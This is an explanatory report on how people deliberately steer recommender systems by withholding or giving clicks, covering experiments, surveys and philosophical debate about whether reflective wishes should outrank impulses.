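# When people steer what a recommender learns about them: endorsed preference or manipulation to correct

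## What a withheld click can mean

Recommender systems choose which videos, songs, posts or articles to show each person, based largely on past behavior such as clicks, likes and time spent watching. Many users know this, and some act on it. They skip a clip they would have enjoyed, or play a song they only half like, so that the system will offer them something different later. The system's operator then has to decide whether a click withheld on purpose expresses a considered wish about what to watch or is a distortion to estimate and remove. The same problem arises with AI assistants that infer what people want from what they do. This report uses *learner* for both kinds of system.

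Suppose Ana uses a video service that offers gossip clips and documentaries. On impulse, she clicks 80% of the gossip clips she sees and 40% of the documentaries. The service divides her feed in proportion to her click rates, so gossip gets 80/(80 + 40), or 67%, of it. Ana would rather watch documentaries, so she starts clicking only 20% of the gossip clips and makes herself open 60% of the documentaries. Gossip's share then drops to 20/(20 + 60), or 25%.

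Ben has the same record, 20% and 60%. He likes gossip and sees nothing wrong with liking it, but he fears that if he clicks freely the service will soon show him nothing else. Carla, who also has that record, shares the account with her family and doesn't want them to see a home screen full of gossip. Like Ben, one respondent to a survey by Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, liked certain songs but withheld the thumbs-up to keep similar artists from filling the feed. Carla's concern appears in *Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (2026), a study of people who share AI chatbot accounts. Some avoided topics because a co-user might read the prompt, and others left traces on purpose to look diligent.

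A learner cannot use the click record to tell Ana, Ben and Carla apart. If it starts with equal odds on the three explanations, the odds should stay equal, because each explanation makes this record equally likely. A million more clicks at the same rates would not change that. If the three also share the same impulses, 80% and 40%, even a learner that knew both the impulse rates and the click rates could not tell them apart. Yet they want different things: Ana wants most of the gossip gone, Ben wants it as part of a mix, and Carla may want plenty of it somewhere her family won't look.

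### How clicks become a feed

Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, describes four stages in the working of a social media feed. The platform removes or flags posts that break its rules, narrows the remainder to about 500 candidates for each user, gives every candidate a score, and finally adjusts the order so that, for instance, one creator does not fill the top. A withheld click has its effect on the scores. A simplified scoring formula looks like this:

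Value = 1 × Pr(like) + 3 × Pr(comment) + 10 × Pr(share) + 4 × (expected dwell time) − 6 × Pr(fake account) − 7 × Pr(low-quality news) − 10 × Pr(clickbait)

Pr stands for a probability that the system estimates, and dwell time is how long the person stays on the item. The weights are illustrative, but real systems use formulas of this form. PPC Land reported that the social network X released its ranking code on January 19, 2026. For each post, the code predicts likes, replies, clicks, video views and dwell time, and the chance that the user will press "not interested", mute or block the author, or report the post. According to PPC Land, it then adds up these predictions, giving negative weights to the unfavorable reactions.

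The predictions are based mostly on the user's own history and that of similar users. When Ana stops opening gossip, her predicted engagement with it falls, and so does its score, regardless of why she stopped.

Designers usually assume that a person's reaction to an item depends on the person and the item, not on the algorithm that served it. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023) call this assumption exogeneity in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*. Under it, a skipped YouTube video is treated as evidence of the viewer's taste in videos. The assumption is convenient because it lets a company use data gathered under one algorithm to predict reactions under another. It fails when people choose their reactions with the algorithm in mind, which experiments and interviews suggest that many do.

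In the 2024 paper's model, U(Z, B) is the payoff a person gets from responding to item Z with behaviour B. A naive user picks the B with the highest immediate payoff. A strategic user picks a way of responding that maximises the expected total payoff over T rounds, given a belief about how current behaviour changes later items. With only one round, the two policies are identical. *Naive behaviour* is what a person would do if they gave no thought to what the learner infers from it. *Steering* is acting differently from how one would if nothing were learned from the act, in order to change what the learner does later.

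Cen and colleagues illustrate steering with a user who would enjoy a cat video but doesn't click on it, believing that a click will bring nothing but cat videos from then on. Ben is in the same situation. It requires no inner conflict, but it does depend on a belief about the algorithm, which may be wrong. A user who thinks the platform counts only likes will watch the video to the end and withhold the like, while one who thinks it measures viewing time will stop the video early.

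Carla is a borderline case because her clicks could be the same whether she is steering the recommender or hiding something from people. She is steering if she cares about what the home screen will show next week. If she cares only about the viewing history, which her family can scroll through, she is hiding something from them, and the effect on what the recommender learns is incidental.

Engineers traditionally sort feedback into explicit (ratings, a "not interested" button) and implicit (whatever the system can gather from ordinary use). In *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 users of platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin and found that this division misses a common kind of feedback. They call it "intentional implicit feedback", and it includes acts such as quickly skipping a post in order to see fewer like it. In the log, a skip meant as feedback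 looks the same as any other skip.

### What the learner is trying to estimate

Unlike Ben, Ana disagrees with herself. An *impulsive preference* is a pull towards something in the moment, which the person may or may not endorse. An *endorsed preference* is one the person stands behind on reflection, whether or not they act on it. Brown takes the distinction from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who separated our spontaneous desires from our desires about which desires to have. Brown's example is a lawyer who chose the career to please her parents. She wants to be a lawyer enough to turn up every day, but on reflection she would rather paint.

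*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes the problem from the supplier's side, using the example of a host deciding whether to refill a bowl of potato chips that a party guest has nearly emptied. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that somebody will take the bowl away. With salad, the host would have little to worry about. In the paper's model, every item has one value for an impulsive self and another for a reflective self, and whenever the impulsive value is positive, the user moves on to the next item before the reflective self can decide whether to stop. Longer sessions can therefore mean a happier user or a less happy one, and the platform can't tell which from session length alone. The paper treats the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual ones. That is a substantive choice, but it would change nothing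 for Ben, because his reflective self likes gossip too.

What a person endorses can also change during the day. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, imagines someone who wants calm music while working and a favourite, distracting singer when relaxing. If this person refuses the singer's songs while working, that is poor evidence about whether they will want them later, when relaxing.

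By refusing, the listener also gives up songs that would have brought some pleasure, and a few of the refusals may achieve nothing. Shirali's platform optimizes only for listening time. If the singer's songs hold this listener twice as long as calm ones do, the listener has to turn down more than half of them before recommending calm music produces more listening time on average.

So there are several quantities a learner might be after: the next click, enjoyment in the moment, endorsed value. Whichever one it is trying to estimate is its *target of inference*, and until somebody names the target the word "accuracy" has no meaning. Consider the estimate that Ana clicks 20% of gossip clips. As a forecast of next week's clicks on the present service it is exactly right. As an estimate of her naive behaviour it is 60 percentage points too low. As an estimate of how much gossip she would endorse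 watching, nobody can mark it right or wrong from the click log, because the log contains no measurement of endorsement to compare it with. Here are the three users again, on the supposition that their impulses match:

| Target of inference | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next click on a gossip clip | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Click if nothing were learned from it | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Endorsed viewing | mostly documentaries | gossip within a mix | unknown, perhaps gossip in private |

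Only the last row differs, and the learner has no data on it. Kleinberg et al. (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, argue that this problem occurs throughout machine learning about people. Their example is a "smart pantry" that restocks whatever its owner eats. The owner has a weakness for Doritos and used to keep a few small bags in the house. The pantry replaces them with large bags, then adds more. It predicts the owner's eating very well, but the owner had hoped it would learn their preferences.

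Kleinberg et al. compare inferring mental states from behaviour to using sonar. Physicists can convert echo times into distances only because they know how fast sound travels in water. Similarly, behaviour is evidence about a mental state only given some theory of how that state produces the behaviour, and more behavioural data would not make up for the lack of a theory.

### Why a person would teach a machine

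Steering a recommender looks less like cheating when the person and the machine are working toward the same outcome. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced a model of this situation called an assistance game, in which only the person knows the goal, but the machine is scored entirely on how well that goal is met. This is a common-payoff game, meaning that both players get the same score, so neither gains by misleading the other. That gives the machine a reason to learn the goal and the person a reason to teach it, even when teaching means giving something up.

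The paper's toy example shows how large the incentive can be. A person makes two office supplies, in any mix of paperclips and staples. A robot watches, and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. Someone ignoring the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02. But a robot that assumes the person is ignoring it will infer a strong preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on their own supplies and gains 4.1 on the robot's. If the two values sum to 1, anyone who values a paperclip at between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55) comes out ahead overall by making one of each. With no robot watching, only someone who valued the two equally would be willing to do so.

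Ana's withheld click has this structure, because she gives up a clip she would have enjoyed to get a feed she prefers. Her interaction with the video service is an assistance game if the operator scores the service by what Ana wants, but not if the service maximises viewing time, as Shirali's platform does.

### Three ways to read the same record

Under *literal reading*, a recommender interprets each act as if it were naive, so a withheld click counts as evidence that the person doesn't want the item. A literal learner wrongly infers from Ana's 20% and 60% that gossip hardly tempts her. It gives her a feed with 25% gossip, which she welcomes because she chose her clicks for a system that would read them literally.

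*Teaching-aware reading* interprets each act as chosen to inform the learner, and draws the stronger inferences this allows. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show what a literal reader can miss. A robot is helping someone build one of two block structures, A or B. For A, the only good next move is to put a block at the side. For B, the side and the top are equally good. A literal robot therefore treats a side placement as twice as likely under A as under B. If the person wants A and the robot starts with 25% belief in A, a side placement raises that belief only to 40%, so the robot still expects B and builds the wrong structure. Whenever its starting belief in A is below one third, no move by the person on that turn can prevent this. A teaching-aware robot infers A from the side placement, because a person who wanted B, and cared what the robot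 would infer, would have used the top to rule out A.

This reading treats Ana's refusal of a temptation as stronger evidence than mere lack of interest, so it might reduce her gossip to below 25%, which could suit her. It would probably overcorrect for Ben, who meant "not only this" rather than "less of this", and it would treat Carla's behavior as a lesson about her tastes that she never meant to give.

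*Discounting* means estimating and removing the effect of steering to recover naive behaviour. Done perfectly, it gives Ana back her 67% gossip. An operator would still want it when forecasting clicks under a new algorithm, because users have not yet learned to steer that algorithm. Cen and colleagues think the correction is extremely hard in practice, because people steer for many reasons and in many ways. Switching to a signal that users aren't managing yet helps only briefly. If people choose their likes strategically, a platform can track how fast they scroll, but only until they hear about it and start to manage their scrolling too.

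Taking users at their word doesn't settle how an operator should respond, because it can mean believing a click or obeying a request. Ana's withheld click is untrue as a report that gossip doesn't tempt her, but sincere as a request for less gossip. An operator who reads it literally believes the untrue report and so happens to grant the request, while one who discounts it corrects the report but denies the request.

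Written requests don't remove the ambiguity, because what people ask for and what they click overlap only in part. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an audit of personalised news recommendation, compared the interests that 698 users had stated with the categories they clicked. The most-clicked category was among the stated interests for 77% of users, not far above the 62% for randomly shuffled profiles. The overlap between the two lists, measured as categories on both divided by categories on either, averaged 0.23, against 0.16 for the shuffled profiles. Some of the gap may be due to temptation, and some is probably because people read more widely than they think to list. A news service that selected stories by clicks would often show the same person different news from one that selected them by stated interests.

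## Establishing whether people steer, and why

Before choosing among these readings, an operator needs to know whether its users steer at all. Click logs can't show this, but an experiment can. Steering, unlike naive behaviour, depends on what people believe the algorithm tracks and whether they think their current behaviour will affect later recommendations. So a researcher can give everyone the same kind of content, change one of those beliefs, and observe what people do, without having to find out what anyone likes. If behaviour changes and nothing else differed, some people were not behaving naively.

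### The music-player experiment

Cen and colleagues ran this test on a music player they built, with hypotheses taken from a repeated-game model that some of them had published earlier. They recruited 750 people from an online panel and dropped 28 for technical problems, 50 for failing attention checks and 15 for extreme behaviour, which left 657. Each person listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart a song, or jump ahead within it. The player drew songs at random from a bank of 196, regardless of what the participant did. On a real service, people who behave differently soon hear different songs, so it is impossible to tell whether the belief or the music changed their behaviour.

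At the start, the researchers told half of the participants that they were testing a music-discovery algorithm, which would recommend songs at the end for participants to rate. They told the other half that they wanted to learn what the general population likes. In the first session, they asked everyone to behave as they would on Spotify or Pandora. Before the second, they divided participants at random again. They told one group that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, another that it would give more weight to listening time, and a third nothing new. Combining these three groups with the two stated purposes gives six conditions, which is called a "3-by-2" design.

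| Average change | Told that likes matter (compared with told nothing) | Told that listening time matters (compared with told nothing) | Expecting recommendations (compared with not) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes and dislikes | +2.9 | −3.0 | +3.6 |
| Skips within five seconds | no clear change | no clear change | +3.0 |
| Pauses, restarts and jumps within a song | no clear change | no clear change | +6.9 |
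| Listening time per song | no clear change | no clear change | shorter |

People told that likes matter pressed like or dislike 11.7 times on average, compared with 6.4 times for people told that listening time matters. Both groups had the same songs and buttons. The messages also affected the share of people who pressed like or dislike no more than once, which was 4% in the "likes" group, 15% among those told nothing, and 23% in the "listening time" group.

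People expecting recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes, but they also skipped more songs in the first five seconds, so they got through more songs and had more occasions to press a button. Per song played, the estimated increase in their likes and dislikes was no larger than its standard error. The prospect of recommendations mostly made people sift through songs. Cen and colleagues interpret this as training the algorithm at the expense of enjoying the music, which would be steering, but it isn't evidence that anyone misreported their taste. Someone who enjoys a song and presses "like" only because the recommender will learn from it is steering by this report's definition, yet taking that "like" literally gives the right conclusion about their taste. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about people like Ana, who refuse things they would enjoy.

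Cen and colleagues were surprised to find no good evidence that hearing that likes matter had a larger effect on participants who expected recommendations. It should have, if people adapt to what the algorithm tracks in order to get better recommendations. They suggest that people drew on their experience of other services and assumed that likes work best, whatever the message had said. Some may also have brought a habit of steering from Spotify. A less favourable explanation is that some participants took the message as an instruction.

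Psychologists call this last possibility a demand effect, in which participants do what they think the experimenter expects. Cen and colleagues give three reasons for rejecting it as the main explanation. First, each participant saw only one description of the study's purpose, which revealed nothing about how the algorithm worked, yet expecting recommendations changed every measured behaviour, including pauses and jumps, which no message mentioned. Second, people told about listening time gave fewer likes, although their message didn't mention likes. Third, expecting recommendations added 5.6 quick skips among people under 35 but only 1.3 among older people, although both groups had read the same text.

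The point about likes is the weakest of these, because a participant eager to please might well stop pressing "like" on hearing that listening time is what counts. The breadth of the changes is harder to explain this way, though a person could also give extra feedback as a favour to researchers testing a new algorithm. The difference between frequent and less frequent users is further evidence of steering. Expecting recommendations added 4.7 likes and dislikes among people who used music services more than once a week and 1.5 among the rest, so those with more to gain from good recommendations did more to get them. Demand effects may well have inflated the response to the three messages, but it is difficult to see how they could have produced all the other results.

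### How common steering is

An average effect doesn't show how many people produced it. After the experiment, Cen and colleagues asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to their algorithm or "hide" things from it. About 47% of the answers described steering, 28% did not, and 25% were unclear. The researchers had ChatGPT sort the answers in ten separate sessions. The 47% figure had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across sessions, so a single session could easily have returned 30% or 65%. The question also gave two examples of steering before asking for the participant's own, which probably encouraged people to say yes. For both reasons, the 47% is best taken to mean only that many participants reported steering.

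Surveys with fixed answers avoid the sorting problem. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) includes a survey of 591 people, of whom 234 answered about TikTok and 392 about Netflix. Some 53% of the TikTok group and 54% of the Netflix group said they give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down because they want to see more or less of such content. When shown something unwanted, 51% on TikTok and 31% on Netflix scroll past it faster than they otherwise would, or change how they treat other content. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2025), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, surveyed 100 American users in May 2025. Sixty-eight had at some point interacted with an item so that they would see it more, and 62 had avoided interacting so that they would see it less. (Thirty-two had tried to influence other people's feeds.)

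These numbers measure different kinds of behavior. Services provide thumbs buttons so that people will use them to shape recommendations, and it is not alarming that half of users do. The behavior of the 62 who avoided interacting is much closer to the withheld click, but they were asked whether they had ever done it, so the figure includes people who did it once as well as people who do it daily.

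People may also steer without noticing. In the music experiment, participants who said they hadn't changed their behaviour between sessions responded to the researchers' messages about as strongly as those who said they had. Self-reports can therefore err in both directions.

Some specialists had expected much less of this. Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023) of Google Research wrote in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* that strategic behaviour by users, "if existent at all, is likely to be relatively limited". The disagreement is partly about definitions, since they call an act strategic only if it anticipates how another agent will act or react. In their terms, a listener who plays a dull track to be offered better ones by the same artist is merely planning if the listener sees the algorithm as fixed or as acting in the listener's interest. The same listener would be strategic if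 they thought the service was pushing certain music regardless of their interests, and acted to prevent it.

Much of the steering that people report is planning in this sense, so the surveys don't refute the prediction as intended. They do count against the simpler expectation, in the same passage, that users will mostly just choose the option they prefer. The distinction is still useful to an operator, because a planner has reason to keep sending signals the learner can use, whereas a user who sees the service as an opponent may try to confuse it.

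### Reasons people give

Cen and colleagues reviewed the survey answers by hand to find out why people steer. The themes they found, together with interviews from China, suggest four main motives: avoiding repetition, helping the algorithm, protecting a profile from stray clicks, and concealment.

Ben's motive is to avoid repetition. Several survey respondents disliked being pigeonholed. To stay unpredictable, one subscribes to dozens of YouTube channels, clicks "like" on videos they dislike and "dislike" on videos they like, and leaves the room with something playing. They find the videos they do want to watch on their subscriptions page. In the interviews by Li and colleagues, 18 of the 34 participants had tried to make their feeds more varied. Of the 29 behaviours that the researchers linked to this goal, 24 were indirect, such as searching for something new or skipping what they usually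 watch. To get rid of inappropriate content, by contrast, people used explicit controls such as "not interested" in 10 of 12 cases. One participant watched a couple of videos about OpenAI, found his feed full of AI, and stayed off the app until it subsided. Such people withhold clicks because they have had enough of a topic for now.

Other people steer to help the algorithm find what they like. One respondent hated a Blink-182 song but loved the band and punk music generally, so they gave the song a thumbs-up to get more music of that kind. The rating misstated their opinion of the song but accurately indicated what they wanted to hear next. In Li and colleagues' interviews with 23 participants, the most common goal was to get more relevant recommendations. One participant deliberately spent more time on videos about snowboarding, a new interest, than on videos about badminton, an interest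 the app had already registered. Another talked loudly about topics near the phone, hoping the app was listening.

Other people are content with their profile and want to protect it. Wu, Huang and colleagues, in *Auditing Personalized Recommendation Algorithms Through Spontaneous Click-Based User Interaction*, interviewed 14 users of Xiaohongshu, a Chinese lifestyle-sharing app. Participants were keenly aware of what they did not click on, and four worried about clicking on the wrong post. One had opened a post out of curiosity and then kept receiving similar ones. (This study shares an author and a platform with that of Li and colleagues, so the two are not fully independent.) An American respondent to the music survey keeps many YouTube accounts so that links from friends won't count toward their profile, and another worries when a friend searches for music on their phone. These people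 often avoid clicking on things they would like to see once, so a learner can infer very little about what they dislike from what they don't click.

Carla's motive is concealment. Some survey respondents make embarrassing searches only in a private browser window, to avoid the related advertisements they expect afterwards. Only two of the people Li and colleagues interviewed had acted to protect their privacy, and both had switched off personalisation instead of managing their clicks. But people may be reluctant to tell an interviewer what they hide.

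Not every misleading click is steering. In *Digital Twins*, 11% of TikTok users and 7% of Netflix users said they watch or like things they don't particularly enjoy in order to be polite or support a creator, and they may not be thinking about their own feed when they do.

None of the four motives quite matches Ana's. Cen and colleagues set aside conflict within a person as a separate matter. The nearest cases are three participants in Li and colleagues' study who had turned personalisation off, some for privacy and some to keep the app from becoming addictive. All of them eventually turned it back on because the feed had become less relevant and less engaging. So there is fairly good evidence that people withhold clicks to escape monotony, but only weak evidence that they do so to build the feed they aspire to. An operator who knows only that a user withheld a click has more reason to attribute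 it to Ben's motive than to Ana's.

The music experiment could not show whether steering works, since the songs in the sessions were random whatever people did. Participants in the interviews had mixed results. Some had to mark similar posts "not interested" several times before anything changed. Another had moved on to a new anime series and searched for it, but the app kept recommending the old one. It's also unclear how far the experiment's findings apply elsewhere. Its participants were told what the algorithm tracked, while users of real services have to guess, and people may behave differently with news or job listings than with pop songs.

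### Evidence from live platforms

Cen and colleagues called for experiments on real platforms. The two closest, from 2025 and 2026, show why such experiments are difficult, but neither isolates steering.

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform's campaign to get users to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted the ranking of videos in which celebrities urged viewers to go to bed. Among users who received the campaign, late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%. The increases persisted for weeks after the boost ended. The researchers' explanation is that some users liked celebrity content more than the recommender had estimated, and that it learned this from their responses to the campaign and kept recommending related videos.

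During a test of steering, the content users see doesn't stay fixed, and the changes can affect their behavior even if nobody is steering. Suppose a platform tells some users that likes now count for more, and they start to like more posts. The recommender will learn from those likes and change their feeds, and within days the users will be reacting to different posts. A comparison after a month would mix the effect of the message with the effect of the new feed.

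Experiments that turn personalisation off have a similar problem. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports a field experiment that did this for some users of a platform called TipTop. They used the platform less and saw less toxic content, but shared toxic content at a higher rate. They were also seeing a different selection of posts, which could explain the higher rate by itself, so the result doesn't establish that people share more freely when there is no algorithm to train.

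A platform could get closer to the music-player design by reserving a row of the home screen for items drawn at random from one pool. It would tell half its users that clicks in this row affect their recommendations and the other half that they don't, and make both statements true. The comparison should use the first session, before the recommender has had time to change the rest of the screen for only one group.

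### Telling the motives apart

A test of this kind can show that people steer, but an operator also wants to know whether a given user resembles Ana, Ben or Carla. These three have matching click records, so the operator has to change the circumstances and see who starts clicking. The table shows how each of three promises is expected to change how often each of them clicks on gossip, assuming they believe the promise and have the same impulses.

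| The service promises that | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| clicks in this row will not affect recommendations | rises | rises | rises |
| gossip will never exceed a third of the feed | stays low | rises | stays low |
| nobody else can see the home screen or viewing history | stays low | stays low | rises |

When an operator promises that clicks in a row of recommendations won't count, people click much as they would if they weren't thinking about what the recommender learns. Those clicks shouldn't be treated as what people really want. Ana's 80% click rate in such a row measures temptation, and she would be dismayed to find her feed rebuilt around it. If the promise doesn't change what people click, the result is hard to interpret, because they may not believe the promise or may be keeping up a habit they learned elsewhere. If the operator later trains on those clicks, it will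 have broken its promise, and users who find out will have good reason to disbelieve the next one.

A cap on gossip should lead Ben to click on it freely, since he holds back only because he fears a flood. But it also weakens Ana's reason for holding back. Under her service's proportional rule, giving in to her impulses would raise gossip from 25% of her feed to 67%, but with the cap it would rise only to 33%. She might decide that preventing such a small increase isn't worth the effort, start clicking, and look just like Ben. A lower cap wouldn't solve this, because it would make the increase even smaller. The operator could test several caps, and should be wary of classifying anyone based on only one.

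The privacy promise is aimed at Carla. For the test to work, the service has to keep other people from seeing the screen and the history, while continuing to learn and telling users so. An ordinary private mode wouldn't work because it both hides the record and stops the learning. If Carla clicks more in that mode, so might Ana, Ben and anyone else who doesn't want a friend's link to affect their profile.

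A button that excludes a single item from the profile is a simpler check for stray clicks. Someone who opens a friend's link and then excludes it is probably protecting a feed they like. They could also be removing something embarrassing, so the operator shouldn't assume they disliked the item.

Finally, an operator can ask people why they skipped something. The question should come soon after the skip and offer several reasons, including "no particular reason", because giving steering as an example encourages people to report it. The operator should not ask simulated users instead to save money. *Digital Twins* compared its human respondents with language-model imitations built from each person's earlier survey answers. On Netflix, 54% of the people said they use thumbs ratings to shape their recommendations, compared with 99.5% of their imitations.

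## Deciding whether the reflective wish should outrank the impulse

Suppose Ana tells the operator that she skips gossip clips because they tempt her but she would rather watch documentaries, and the operator believes her. Somebody still has to decide whether the feed should follow what she wants when she answers the question or what she wants when a clip appears. In their potato-chip paper, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan assumed that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones. Philosophers and economists have argued about that assumption since the 1970s, mostly using examples of addicts, dieters and people who can't get out of bed.

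### The argument from endorsement

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt (1971) distinguishes first-order from second-order desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as open a clip. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or be rid of, a first-order one. Frankfurt calls the desire that moves someone to act their "will". Someone has a second-order volition when they want a particular desire to be their will. Frankfurt does not count a creature without such volitions as a person, however well it can reason about getting what it wants.

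Frankfurt illustrates this with three drug addicts who have the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates it, fights it and always loses. The wanton addict may also have conflicting desires about the drug, but doesn't care which one he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his condition, and would try to revive the craving if it faded. Ana is like the unwilling addict but resists more successfully, since by steering she turns down three quarters of the gossip clips she would otherwise open. Ben is closer to the willing addict, because he likes gossip and is content to like it. In Frankfurt's account, the unwilling addict identifies himself with one of his desires and withdraws from the other. He can therefore coherently say that the craving moves him against his will, even though it is his own.

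Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, agrees that people sometimes act on desires they don't stand behind, but explains this by distinguishing desiring something from valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet without seeing any good in doing so. In other cases, people value what they desire but want it more strongly than they think it deserves. Ana is in this position if she considers gossip harmless fun that takes up too many of her evenings. Watson suggests that a person's values are the ends and principles that, when calm and honest with themselves, they would say make for a good and defensible life.

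He adds two qualifications that matter for a recommender. First, values must have some influence on what a person does. If Ana were never inclined to watch documentaries, we could reasonably deny that she valued them, but she opens 40% of them on impulse. Second, some things are worth doing only because we have appetites. Many people, for example, would be uneasy at the thought of losing their hunger and taking their nourishment in capsules. So Ana's values may well include some gossip, and a reflective wish need not be highbrow.

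Applied to Ana, the argument goes like this:

1. Ana wants gossip when she sees it, but when she thinks about it calmly, she judges that documentaries deserve most of her viewing time.
2. Her calm judgement expresses what she stands for better than the strength of the temptation does.
3. Anyone acting on Ana's behalf should go by what she stands for.
4. Ana withholds clicks in order to carry out her calm judgement.

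A service acting on her behalf should therefore give her the feed she is steering towards, with about 25% gossip, rather than restore the 67%.

Neither Frankfurt nor Watson defends the claim about acting on someone's behalf. They were writing about free will, to explain how a desire can be more or less a person's own. A doctor could accept everything they say about the unwilling addict and still wonder whether to lock the medicine cabinet. It is easy to overlook that the claim needs its own defense, because the conclusion is appealing in Ana's case.

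### Reflective wishes that are whims, or borrowed

Frankfurt concedes in a footnote that people can form second-order volitions capriciously, with no serious thought about what is at stake. Ana might read an article about attention spans on Monday, resolve to watch only documentaries, and lose interest by Thursday. For three days she meets Frankfurt's definition. In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly cites Emma Bovary, who sews clothes for the poor and wants to teach her daughter to read. Flaubert describes her as "indulging" in charity, and Ana's resolution could presumably be an indulgence too.

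Watson objects more generally that the fact that a desire is about another desire doesn't explain why it should prevail. It is just one more desire in the conflict, and Ana could be as indifferent to the outcome at the second level as the wanton addict is at the first. Frankfurt anticipated this and answered that a decisive commitment ends the series, because someone who has made one has decided that no further question remains. Watson finds this arbitrary, since refusing to ask more questions doesn't explain why the last answer should have authority.

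Watson's own account avoids the problem by starting from judgements of worth. Ana asks how to spend her evenings, not which of her desires she prefers. She concludes that documentaries are the better use of her evenings, and for that reason wishes gossip tempted her less. Monday's resolution would fail his test if Ana couldn't say, once calm, what was good about it. He also warns that some desires colour a person's judgement while they last, and this can surely happen with a burst of self-improvement as well as with lust. An operator who wants to rely on a reflective wish should therefore look for one that recurs over several weeks and in different moods.

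Borrowed wishes are harder to detect. Watson describes someone who has learned to think that divorce is always wrong and still recoils from it, despite seeing no justification for staying married. The aversion resembles a value because it comes with moral language and guilt, but Watson counts it as one more desire independent of the person's judgement. If Ana avoids gossip only because her mother called it trash, and sees nothing wrong with it herself, then the argument from endorsement favours the gossip. A wish with a family history can still be Ana's own, since everyone gets their values from somewhere. The test is whether she would defend it today, which a click log can't show.

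### Acting well against one's own judgement

Even a sincere and settled judgement can be wrong about what the person has reason to do. In a 2000 paper, the philosopher Nomy Arpaly gives the example of Emily, who believes she ought to finish a doctorate in chemistry. Emily grows restless and unhappy because of features of the programme that make it a bad fit for her, and she leaves while still believing she should stay. As *acting rationally* (2019), a blog post about the paper, puts it, Emily quits rationally without having deliberated about quitting. Her feelings responded to good reasons that she had missed when deliberating.

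Arpaly's better-known case is Huckleberry Finn, who thinks he ought to turn in Jim, a man escaping from slavery, but helps him instead. Philosophers call acting against one's better judgement akrasia, and Arpaly calls Huck's version "inverse akrasia" because his judgement was bad and his action good. Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, argues that a careful reading of the novel, particularly one that takes account of the final part, doesn't support the lesson she draws. This weakens the example more than the argument, which Emily's case supports just as well.

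Something similar could be true of Ana. Perhaps she reads reports all day and is tired by nine, and her sister follows the same celebrities, so the clips give them something to talk about. Both are good reasons to watch some gossip, but Ana doesn't consider them when she decides that documentaries are better for her. In that case, her 80% click rate partly reflects these reasons, not just weakness.

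According to Metapsychology's review of *Unprincipled Virtue*, the book in which Arpaly discusses Huck, her claim seems to hold when the person's best judgement rests on ignorance, bias or some other error. An operator would need grounds for thinking that Ana's judgement is defective in this way. Her temptation isn't evidence of that, because she would feel it whether or not she was overlooking something. It would help to know whether the pull varies with the supposed reasons. Opening gossip mainly on days when she is tired or has a call with her sister would favour the Emily story, while opening whatever has the most lurid thumbnail would not.

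Who gets to act on the better reasons also matters. Emily left the programme herself, and nothing in Arpaly's argument implies that the university should have expelled her for her own good. Ana can likewise act against her judgement whenever she likes by opening a clip. The argument does support keeping gossip easy to find, so that Ana has the chance to find out that she was wrong.

### Two selves and no referee

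Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, doubts that anyone can settle these conflicts by weighing one wish against the other. He contrasts two travellers who expect to want the late movie. The first makes sure the hotel room has a television, as people normally would. The second asks for a room without one because of that expectation, and may even pay extra. In the normal case, something like a referee gives each mood its turn. In the second case there is no referee, and people behave as if two selves took turns in command, each with strong views about what should happen during the other's turn.

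Schelling's hardest example is Captain Ahab, begging his crew not to cauterise the stump of his leg. Hardly anyone thinks the sailors should have let him go. Schelling first thought the case was easy, since Ahab would surely thank them afterwards, but he came to doubt what the thanks would prove. A man who isn't about to be burned can easily say that the burning is worth it. Schelling concluded that he couldn't tell whether an hour of extreme pain was worth the life it saved, and that in holding Ahab down he would simply be taking sides. He makes the same point about getting up in the morning. He writes only when awake, so "the self that might prefer bed goes unrepresented." Similarly, an operator who asks Ana about her viewing on a Sunday afternoon hears only her reflective side.

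That worry about absent selves has less force for withheld clicks than for surveys. Ana declines a gossip clip while looking at it, unlike the hotel guest, who gets rid of the television before the temptation arises. On three quarters of the occasions when she would otherwise have clicked, her reflective wish prevailed while she was tempted.

An operator can't assume that a deliberate signal is a reflective one, because impulsive selves plan too. This counts against a proposal by the philosopher Jon Elster, reported by Schelling, for choosing between the selves. Typically only one self plans ahead and arranges constraints on the other, and Elster takes this as a basis for calling it the authentic one. By that test, any steering of a recommender would count as authentic, since steering is planning. *Self-Constraint versus Self-Liberation* (Cowen, 1991) shows how impulsive selves plan. During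 the Second World War, some Americans who heard radio appeals for war bonds telephoned at once to commit themselves before they had second thoughts. Someone who would rather drink than go camping can take on work that requires being on call at weekends. On a video service, Ana could serve an impulse in the same way by following a dozen gossip channels at midnight so that tomorrow's feed will be full of them.

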